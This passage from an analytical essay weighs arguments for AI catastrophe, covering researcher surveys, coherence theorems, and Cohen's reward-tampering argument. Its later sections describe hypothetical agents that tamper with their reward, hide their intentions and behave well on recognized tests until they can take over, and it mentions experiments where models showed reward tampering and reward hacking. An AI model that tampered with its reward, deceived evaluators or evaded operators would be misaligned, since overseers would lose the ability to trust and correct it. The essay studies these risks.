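If November 2029 comes without a takeover, that alone will not show that Christiano was wrong, though many people will conclude that it does. Someone who started out thinking his 50% forecast and a sceptic's 1% were equally likely to be right should still give his about a one in three chance after three years of full-speed development without a takeover. If governments had slowed development during those years, his forecast would not have been tested.

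Forecasts can also put dates too late. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest software time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By November the longest horizon was 27 hours, though on a harder set of tasks, so her original forecast now looks more accurate than her retraction.

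Kokotajlo's dates have moved as well. In August 2026 he gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would exist before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all expected such AI in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They had just seen METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Changing a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but a date that moves by more than a year in three months is an unreliable basis for a policy that takes ten years to carry out.

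A missed date doesn't refute the takeoff argument, because the argument is about what will happen once AI reaches a certain ability, not when it will get there. This also makes the argument hard to check until AI reaches that ability, when checking matters most. In 1965, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. That prediction failed, but the failure didn't refute his claim that such a machine would design even better machines.

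## How surveyed researchers rate the intelligence explosion

The concerned scientists are a small, self-selected part of their field, and most machine learning researchers have never published an opinion on the intelligence explosion. In the best-known of the few surveys on the question, from October 2023, more researchers doubted the argument for an explosion than believed it, but most thought that AI pursuing the wrong goals was an important problem.

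### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. Katja Grace, who hosted the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, leads the series. The team writes to every author it can reach who published at certain leading AI venues the year before. The 2022 survey covered two conferences and got 738 replies. In 2023 the team expanded to six venues and offered participants $50. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with a working email address.

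To keep the survey short, most questions went to a random subset of respondents, and 299 people responded to the argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument was roughly that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and this loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

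Only 9% thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, and another 20% thought it "likely". A further 24% gave it about even odds, and the other 47% split almost equally between "unlikely" and "quite unlikely". The median answer was about even odds, as in 2022, but respondents who thought the argument unlikely to be correct outnumbered those who thought it likely by about eight to five.

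The argument begins by assuming that AI does nearly all the research, so respondents who think AI will never get that far could still have called the argument likely. Most sceptics presumably doubted the feedback loop itself, perhaps because ideas get harder to find or because experiments need more chips.

### Two years and thirty years

Two other random groups had to imagine that "high-level machine intelligence" already existed, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimated what would happen within the next two years and the next thirty.

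| Median probability, 2023 | Replies | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 298 | 20% | 80% |
| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 282 | 10% | 60% |

The two-year answers measure belief in the classical premise of a fast takeoff, though by a lenient standard, since two years is far longer than the fast takeoff Bostrom described. The thirty-year answers measure only belief that AI will eventually go far beyond human ability. Someone who expects decades of steady improvement could give a high probability for thirty years and almost none for two.

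The median respondent thought vastly superhuman AI within thirty years was more likely than not, but gave it only a one in ten chance of arriving quickly enough for the classical argument. The 2024 *Science* paper relied on the premise that progress has no fundamental reason to stop at the human level, which is close to the thirty-year claim.

The two-year figures still contain a faint trace of the feedback loop. Suppose the chance of vastly superhuman AI were the same in every year and came to 60% over thirty years. The chance for the first two years would then be

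$$1-(1-0.6)^{2/30}\approx 0.06$$

or 6%, and respondents said 10%. For the technological speed-up, the same calculation gives 10%, and they said 20%. Treating medians as one person's beliefs is crude, but respondents do seem to have thought a jump somewhat more likely at the start than later on.

The wording makes both rows harder to interpret. AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so respondents could count machines that were only far cheaper than people. The speed-up question was about technology worldwide, whereas Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper is mainly about AI software. The two years also start late, because high-level machine intelligence has to do every task, including physical work. AI might take over AI research long before it can wire a house. In that case, much of an explosion could be over before the two years began.

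These answers hardly changed over time. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the same medians for 2016, except that the median for vastly superhuman AI within thirty years was then 50%. Respondents' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive changed much more. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047.

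### Wrong goals and power-seeking

AI Impacts also showed respondents a passage in which Stuart Russell summarizes the alignment problem. According to Russell, a machine's objective may not match human values, and any sufficiently capable system will try to survive and gain resources in order to complete its task. People may then, like King Midas, get exactly what they ask for rather than what they want.

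Of the 1,322 who answered, 54% called this problem very important or one of the most important in the field, 32% called it moderately important, and 14% dismissed it. Most (57%) thought it harder than other problems in AI, but about as many considered work on it today less valuable than work on other AI problems as considered it more valuable.

86% thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, while 29% thought the explosion argument was likely to be correct. These figures exaggerate the difference in support, because a problem can be important even if it has only a 10% chance of occurring, whereas anyone who gave the explosion argument a 10% chance of being correct had to tick "quite unlikely". AI Impacts also named Russell, a famous textbook author, as the source of his argument, but attributed the explosion argument to "some people".

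It is fairer to compare answers to the same question over time. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents did in 2016, while support for the intelligence explosion argument barely changed.

Russell's passage combines misspecified objectives with instrumental convergence, and respondents may have been endorsing mainly the first. Another group of about 650 estimated how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%, even though a few systems with the trait would have been enough to count.

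Hinton, Bengio and Russell therefore keep a premise that their colleagues were noticeably less sure of. The conflict is not quite direct, because Russell's claim is about sufficiently capable systems, and respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving only by 2047, four years after the date in the question.

The *Science* paper's emphasis fits this pattern of opinion fairly well. Anyone trying to persuade other researchers had good reason to focus on bad goals and say little about an intelligence explosion, which nearly half of those researchers considered unlikely.

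### Subsamples, wording and missing replies

A group of 299 is small but not uselessly so. The usual 95% margin of error on the 47% who rejected the explosion argument is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.47\times 0.53}{299}}\approx 0.057$$

or just under six percentage points either way. The lead of sceptics over believers is too large to be a fluke of which respondents got the question. The median is less secure, because if the share of sceptics were really 51%, the median answer would be "unlikely".

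The small groups come from random assignment, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, though critics have taken them as a sign that many people refused to answer. The *FAQ* reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even the most-skipped one, about when AI could do the job of an AI researcher, got answers from 90%.

The margin of error doesn't reflect any bias from the 85% who never replied. AI Impacts tried to limit that bias by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. Only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so campaigners can't account for much of the result. But most of the 299 were probably judging an argument they hadn't studied closely.

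Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating all tasks, the forecast date was 2047. When it asked about automating all occupations, which is nearly the same event, the date was 2116. The survey used only one wording for the explosion argument, so the effect of wording on those answers is unknown.

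The respondents' forecasts also give some reason to think they underestimated AI. They expected it to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, which put the theorems in the 2040s at the earliest. AI systems were already producing hundreds of them in 2026. Experts in a later survey similarly underestimated AI's progress in programming. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard coding problems, and that AI was already advancing much faster than that.

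Those forecasts were about when AI would reach a given ability, while the explosion questions were about what would happen afterwards. A sceptic could have been badly wrong about when AI would first prove a theorem and still be right about diminishing returns. But people who underestimated AI at mathematics and coding may also have underestimated how useful it would be in research.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

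For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

The 80% figure cannot be generalised to the whole field. The interviewers invited 182 people. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion, eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and contacts from a training program for AI safety researchers. They also looked for critics, but all these routes favour people who already find the subject interesting. David Krueger,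 one of the interviewers, is among the concerned scientists.

Sixteen of the 25 participants doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical constraints. Twenty ranked automated research among the worst risks, so at least 11 participants did both.

They could do so because their worries didn't require an explosion. Eighteen saw automated research as making other AI dangers worse, and one said it "just speeds up other threat models". Seventeen feared that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind, which could happen even if research went three times as fast rather than ten. Chan and colleagues gave the premise much the same role a year later.

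Academics were more sceptical than company researchers. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Only two participants dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement altogether.

Company researchers may be better informed than academics. One former employee, describing how fast AI had advanced, said that the arguments people raised in earlier years "just turned out to be false". But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics face pressure too. One participant said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviews can't show how much of the difference between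 the two groups comes from knowledge and how much from selection or social pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* can't show this either, because a list of signatories doesn't reveal how many of their colleagues disagreed.

The contrast is also based on only seven current company researchers and nine academics. One author alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions on some questions. The team did not check whether a second person would have classified the answers the same way.

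The 20 out of 25 and AI Impacts' 29% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that opinion swung towards the explosion. Field and colleagues counted people who saw a serious risk, whereas AI Impacts asked whether an argument was correct. The interviewers also defined an explosion as a process that eventually sustains itself without people, and set no minimum speed.

Some participants named evidence that would change their minds, and some of that evidence has since appeared. They said AI could handle software tasks of one or two hours, and several proposed projects of 40 hours or more as a milestone. Measured in doublings, METR's latest estimate of 27 hours covers most of that gap. However, 15 participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which many of them expected to be harder for AI. METR's tasks have checkable answers, so they provide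 much more evidence about the first ability than the second.

### Newer surveys

A team at University College London surveyed even more researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the number as 4,260 and notes that they responded before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, team member Karanam answers, "our survey suggests not". Grace objects that only 4% of those invited replied. Low concern about an existential threat also doesn't imply disbelief in an intelligence explosion, since someone could expect very fast progress and think it will go well.

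Grace ran the AI Impacts survey again in 2024, and the results could show whether reasoning models changed researchers' views on the intelligence explosion. At the end of October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon".

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked 675 people which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The difference suggests growing unease, but it would show a change of mind only if the two surveys had asked similar people similar questions. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show which premise researchers accept,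 because they could be worried about an intelligence explosion, cyberattacks or lost jobs.

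## Reward maximization in place of coherent utility

When Hinton, Bengio and Russell warn about power-seeking, they assume that an AI system pursues a goal fairly consistently. A system whose goals kept changing would have no steady reason to protect itself. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected steady goals because of the coherence argument, which the scientists leave out of their joint statements. Bengio and Russell rely instead on the claim that a capable enough system trained to maximize reward will try to take control of the reward itself.

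### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and is $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will keep paying for the same swaps.

No utility function fits such preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A. But circular preferences are only one way of failing to maximize expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences among lotteries meet four conditions. A lottery is an option that gives known chances of various outcomes.

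- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that the remaining chance leads to the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

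People often violate independence. In a version of Maurice Allais's famous experiment, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first with all the chances of winning halved. If *u* is utility and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the two preferences require

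$$u(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,u(\$5\text{m}) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\,u(\$1\text{m}) < 0.45\,u(\$5\text{m})$$

The second inequality, when doubled, contradicts the first. Yudkowsky shows how to exploit this contradiction in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A coin flip decides whether the player gets nothing or goes on to the first choice, where a switch is set to the certain million. Before the flip, the player pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the player gets to the first choice, the million is again available for certain, and the player pays another penny to move the switch back.

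Omohundro expected any sufficiently powerful system to remove such weaknesses and guard its utility function, whether its makers used neural networks or theorem provers. Yudkowsky is more careful, granting that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation and that his demonstrations are not proofs. But he argues that a machine much smarter than people would look to them roughly like an expected utility maximizer, because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes.

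His best example is a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one child, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three people. An administrator who paid for the transplant but not the machine could have saved two more people and kept $900,000 by doing the reverse. Someone who saves as many people as the budget allows will behave roughly as if a life had a fixed price, even without thinking of one. The example is convincing, but the administrator starts with a goal. Consistency comes from pursuing that goal well, which doesn't explain how a machine would get a goal.

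### Objections to coherence

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a creature that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other history. Similarly, the victim of a money pump might value going round in circles. So being able to describe a system as maximizing utility doesn't show that it is goal-directed in any worrying sense. Even a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that his argument is technically sound.

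Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah sets the wrong test. She argues that coherence matters if it makes some behaviours more likely, even if it rules none out. A coherent agent could value twitching, but hardly anyone expects a company to build one that does.

Another answer is to restrict what the agent can value. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that acts in a fully predictable world and values only the final state. Some behaviour is then inconsistent. Suppose the agent can reach either of two final states, A or B, from two different starting points, and goes to A from one and to B from the other. Unless it is indifferent between A and B, no ranking of final states explains both choices, and the restriction rules out explaining them by a preference for one route over another.

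Both answers depend on the agent caring about outcomes, which the theorem doesn't establish. Training might make the agent care about them, since companies reward AI systems for results such as correct proofs and working code. This argument is sensible, but its main reason to expect goals is training, and coherence plays only a minor part.

In the essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation, so connecting the two requires showing that an agent that violates any of the four conditions can be exploited. Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness without being exploitable.

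An agent violates completeness if it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose you don't prefer a Fabergé egg to your long-lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference after the dollar is added, you have a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal utility, and the egg plus a dollar would then have higher utility than the album.

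A gap seems to allow a money pump too. An agent might trade the egg for the album, then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up worse off. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it previously turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent therefore refuses the egg minus a dollar. The rule never requires it to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. Such an agent avoids this kind of exploitation without maximizing expected utility. The other three conditions are also in doubt, because the money pumps that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives for them in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) assume completeness.

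A defender of coherence could reply that the rule gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, it refuses every inferior version of the egg, just as it would if it liked the album at least as much as the egg. After thousands of trades it might be hard to tell from an ordinary maximizer, depending on how often options similar to the ones it turned down come up again. Because this resemblance isn't guaranteed, Thornley's objection still defeats the claim that a capable agent must maximize expected utility.

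Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* questions the coherence argument. One difficulty, according to the survey by Bales and colleagues, is that avoiding manipulation and maximizing expected utility are less closely connected than simple versions of the argument assume. It is also unclear how much pressure an AI would face to become coherent. An agent with circular preferences loses nothing until someone offers it the right trades in the right order, and it could limit the damage by refusing to deal with anyone who had cheated it before. Omohundro's machine would look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, but he accepted that it could keep those that took too many resources to fix. Humans control the planet even though most people give inconsistent answers in Allais's experiment.

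These objections don't refute the weaker claim that more capable systems will probably be more consistent about whatever they are good at achieving. But showing that such systems would be dangerous also requires an account of what they will be trying to achieve.

### How an agent comes to tamper with its reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and undergoes adjustments meant to increase the total it can expect:

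$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Reward tampering is when an agent interferes with the process that delivers the reward.

Omohundro discussed an early version of this problem in 2008 under the name "wireheading", after rats that pressed a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. If a chess robot's goal is to maximize the number in the register that counts its wins, it can increase that number directly without playing chess. Omohundro thought that designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world.

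In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards has no such protection. It has to work out from experience what produces reward, and one good hypothesis is that reward comes from the physical mechanism that delivers it.

Imagine an agent that runs a warehouse and receives a score from its manager every evening, averaging 7 out of 10. Its whole history fits two hypotheses. Either reward depends on how well the warehouse runs, or it depends on the number that ends up in the computer's memory. The agent can find out which by leaving the warehouse idle for a day and getting a 10 into the memory some other way. If the warehouse is what matters, it loses 7 that day and goes back to work. If the number is what matters, it gains 3 a day from then on. Let *q* be the probability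 it gives to the number, and *N* the number of days it plans for. Ignoring discounting, the experiment is worthwhile if

$$3qN > 7(1-q)$$

If *q* is 10%, the agent should try it when it plans more than 21 days ahead. If *q* is 1%, it needs to plan more than 231 days ahead. An agent that cares only about today's score would need *q* to be above 70%. The experiment will also favour the number, because the reward system actually uses it.

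Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions one at a time in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It will probably understand the costs and benefits of learning more, and act rationally on them.
3. It will probably not have a strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the physical delivery of reward is what counts.
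4. It can test that hypothesis against the intended one cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead to the warehouse experiment, and the other two let the agent act on the result despite human opposition. On the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen explained why this would be catastrophic. Once the agent has set its reward to the maximum, its main remaining incentive is to keep anything from interrupting that reward. The risk of interruption never reaches zero, and the agent can always reduce it a little further by using more energy. It therefore takes over people's infrastructure and competes with them for resources indefinitely, probably causing extinction as a side effect.

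The assumptions do not hold for every AI system. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards would probably be strongly biased towards the hypothesis that winning at chess is what counts, because the alternative requires it to imagine a planet with a computer on it. Cohen has also designed an agent that works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it would gain nothing by taking over the world outside. Most of Cohen's research looks for agents that violate the assumptions, according to *Michael Cohen*, a profile published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded.

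Cohen nevertheless gives at most a 10% chance that all the dangerous agents built by people who ignore the problem would happen to violate at least one of them. He estimates the overall risk at 39% or more, though this figure is based on personal guesses about laws, enforcement and careless developers. The estimate does not assume a fast takeoff. For the sake of argument, he assumes that human-level AI will certainly come at least a year before AI capable of taking over.

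### Its use by Russell and Bengio

Russell and Bengio adopted the argument in April 2024, when they co-wrote *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The article argues that if an advanced system's objective is to maximize its reward and people might at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop when it gets the chance.

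Cohen and colleagues extend the concern to "long-term planning agents", algorithms that produce plans and prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long period. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example, but the definition also covers systems whose goal comes from something other than reward. Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

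They want a ban because they don't expect testing to reveal the danger. Testers can't give an agent a real opportunity to take over, since it might succeed. They could fake one, but Cohen points out that an agent that recognized the fake would have every reason to behave well until it had passed. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would then not show how the first agent able to recognize a test would behave. A regulator could also do little with the coherence argument, because it applies to any capable machine, whereas the reward argument applies to a type of system that developers could choose not to build.

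Bengio and colleagues call reward tampering the "uniquely rational" solution for an agent that seriously tries to maximize reward, in the same long 2025 paper that contains their argument about power-seeking. They compare the agent to a bear cub that a trainer rewards with fish. The training works until the cub grows into an adult grizzly and realizes it can take the fish itself.

An AI system could reach the same conclusion even if it never tampered with anything during training. It has received rewards for satisfying many different requests, and each time the computer wrote a high value to a memory location. If the system understands how its training works, it can conclude that the value in that location was what mattered. It could then get the maximum reward at every step by writing to that location itself, even when it has no request to satisfy.

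Operators would stop an agent if they noticed it planning to tamper with its reward, so the agent's best plan is to hide its intentions until it has a workable way to take over. According to Bengio and colleagues, the mere possibility of future tampering therefore gives an agent a reason to deceive people and protect itself now. This argument leads to Bostrom's treacherous turn without assuming that the agent has coherent utility.

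They admit that such reasoning would require a deep understanding of computing and machine learning, but add that AI companies are deliberately training systems to do AI research. The direct evidence they cite is much weaker than the theory. In engineered scenarios, existing models had shown weak forms of reward tampering, and one developer had seen a model make unsuccessful attempts.

### What the reward argument requires

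Unlike the coherence argument, the reward argument depends on how developers build a system. Cohen told the podcast that language models, which he called an "unholy hybrid", were technically reinforcement learners but not very strong ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. A system that only imitated people would have no reward to seize, although it might imitate their ambition. Since then, reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems has become a much larger part of training, so language models are now closer to the kind of system the argument describes.

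The argument also requires an agent to care about the distant future. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward a hundred steps away counts for less than 0.003% of an immediate one; with γ at 0.999, it counts for about 90%. Developers generally train language models on separate tasks and give rewards within each task, so the models have no direct reason to care about anything that happens after the task ends. Longer tasks give them reason to care about later events, but even the 27-hour tasks in METR's latest measurements are very short compared with a takeover, which Bengio and colleagues expect to need complex plans over a long time.

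Finally, the argument needs a reason for the agent to keep pursuing reward after training ends and rewards stop. Bengio and colleagues answer that it will keep acting to maximize the rewards its training led it to expect. If so, the danger persists after the system is deployed. But this assumes that training gave the system a desire for reward rather than a habit of doing what earned it.

### Whether training produces a desire for reward

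Alex Turner, whose 2021 theorem about power-seeking was discussed earlier, rejects that assumption in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). Turner's point is easiest to see in one of the simplest reinforcement learning rules:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π for the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R* for the reward and α for the size of the adjustment. A high reward makes the action more likely in future. The reward determines how much the network changes, but the network may never observe it or represent it as something to pursue. An action that the network has never tried gets no such boost, so if it never tampered with its reward in training, this rule has not directly taught it to.

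Turner also compares AI systems with people. Rewards in the brain shape what people want, but most people don't try to maximize the brain's reward signal, and many avoid drugs that would maximize it.

Cohen responds with the example of an agent that is repeatedly placed in unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to observe what earns reward in the first few rounds, work out where the reward comes from, and then pursue it. Cohen argues that no agent can succeed at this without deliberately pursuing reward, and that an agent that finds this strategy useful in the games will try it elsewhere. He considers the comparison with people misleading because evolution gave them many desires they didn't have to learn from reward. Most teenagers, for example, are attracted to other people before they have had any sexual experience.

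Cohen's reply works well for agents that observe their rewards and keep learning from them as they act. It works less well for a language model whose rewards only adjust it during training, and which never sees a score once it is in use. Even the video game player might treat the score as a sign of what counts as winning that game, and have no interest in rewards outside it. Bengio and colleagues can argue that a clever enough model would infer how its training worked, but a model could know where its rewards came from without wanting more of them.

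Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann take a position between these two in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (first appeared in 2022). They expect networks to learn internal goals that correlated with reward during training. If the reward consistently favours the wrong thing, a network may learn to pursue that. It may instead become fixated on the feedback process itself, which is close to Cohen's prediction, or on a feature of the training environment that happened to accompany success.

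An experiment with a simple video game is an example of that last possibility. Researchers rewarded an agent only when it collected a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the end. It had learned to pursue neither the intended goal nor reward. Cohen's argument doesn't strictly apply to an agent this limited, but the experiment shows that training on reward does not automatically produce an agent that seeks reward.

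Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's account is a more plausible description of present training than Cohen's because it allows for several outcomes, but it is also less definite. An agent that certainly wants reward and plans far enough ahead has a clear reason to get rid of people who could cut off its reward, while an agent with some goal that happened to go along with reward might have that reason or might just run to the end of a game level. Ngo and his co-authors therefore have to argue separately that advanced systems will learn long-term, large-scale goals. Mindermann also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Bengio, so at least one researcher considers the two accounts compatible.

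### Consistency in present models

Coherence has meanwhile returned as something researchers can measure. Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 descriptions of possible states of the world. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices, using a model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ and some random variation σ:

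$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Φ converts the difference into a probability, so a model should choose the better outcome more reliably when the gap between the two average utilities is larger. This formula fitted the choices of more capable language models better. Circular preferences over three outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices among three outcomes are circular.

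This is good evidence that larger models give more consistent answers, and it agrees with the weaker claim that the objections to coherence did not rule out. It doesn't answer Thornley, because a model that has to pick one of two options can't report a preferential gap. To detect one, the researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changed. The result also doesn't show that a model would act on its stated preferences over a long task.

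Alexander Hägele and colleagues studied longer behaviour in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They gave models from several companies the same problems repeatedly, including science questions and programming tasks, and divided the errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which isn't. Their measure of incoherence is

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

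Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first model is wrong in a consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were generally more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but on hard problems they were often no more coherent, and sometimes less. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

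The measurements don't fully support that conclusion, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If a better model cuts squared bias from 16 to 1 and variance from 16 to 4, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though its answers vary much less. Errors are also weak evidence about goals, since a chess player can lose every game through a different blunder while still trying to win.

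The study does count against one assumption of the classical argument, that greater capability by itself makes a system's behaviour more coherent. It counts less against Cohen's argument, which is about agents much more capable than present ones. Researchers could test for reward-seeking more directly by repeating a long task many times and checking whether a model finds different ways to raise its score at the expense of the work. Some reward hacking experiments already show models doing this within a single task, but a takeover would require them to keep seeking reward long after the task was over.

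## Value fragility narrowed to misspecified objectives

An AI system that never interferes with its reward can still do harm if its designers misspecify the objective, training the system on something that fails to capture what they want. Hinton, Bengio and Russell rely on this fairly modest engineering claim. The classical premise of value fragility, that even slightly wrong values are ruinous, is much bolder.

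### One missing component

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* argues mostly by imagining minds that have nearly all of our values. Besides the mind that never gets bored, it describes one that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. This mind feels forever that it is making discoveries, falling in love and helping friends, and does none of these things. Another mind values everything people do except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits to not knowing whether such a mind is possible.)

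Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one human value whose omission would be ruinous, though he doesn't think this of every value. He would be happy with a future of strange beings pursuing pleasures we couldn't understand. But he thinks valuable things exist only because something that values them acts to bring them about, so novelty, once lost, wouldn't return if nothing with power over the future cared about it.

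The essay's examples make a good case that some components of human values are indispensable. But each example removes a component completely, whereas a trained system might only give it somewhat too little weight. A mind with half our dislike of repetition might live a rather dull life instead of replaying one moment forever. For the thesis to hold for small errors, nearly every slight departure from human values would have to make the outcome much worse, and the essay doesn't establish that. Katja Grace discusses how fragile value is, along with other doubts about the case for catastrophe, in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*.

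### Two goods and one objective

Russell's version of the worry is about optimization in general. A system that optimizes some variables will often push variables left out of its objective to extreme values, and people may care about those variables. When resources are limited, the system can do better on its objective by taking resources from anything the objective leaves out.

Suppose a system has 100 units to divide between two goods, *x* and *y*, and its objective counts only *x*. It will put all 100 units into *x*. The damage depends on how people actually value the two goods:

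| What people value | Even split (50 and 50) | All in the first good (100 and 0) |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* + √*y* | 14.1 | 10 |
| The smaller of *x* and *y* | 50 | 0 |

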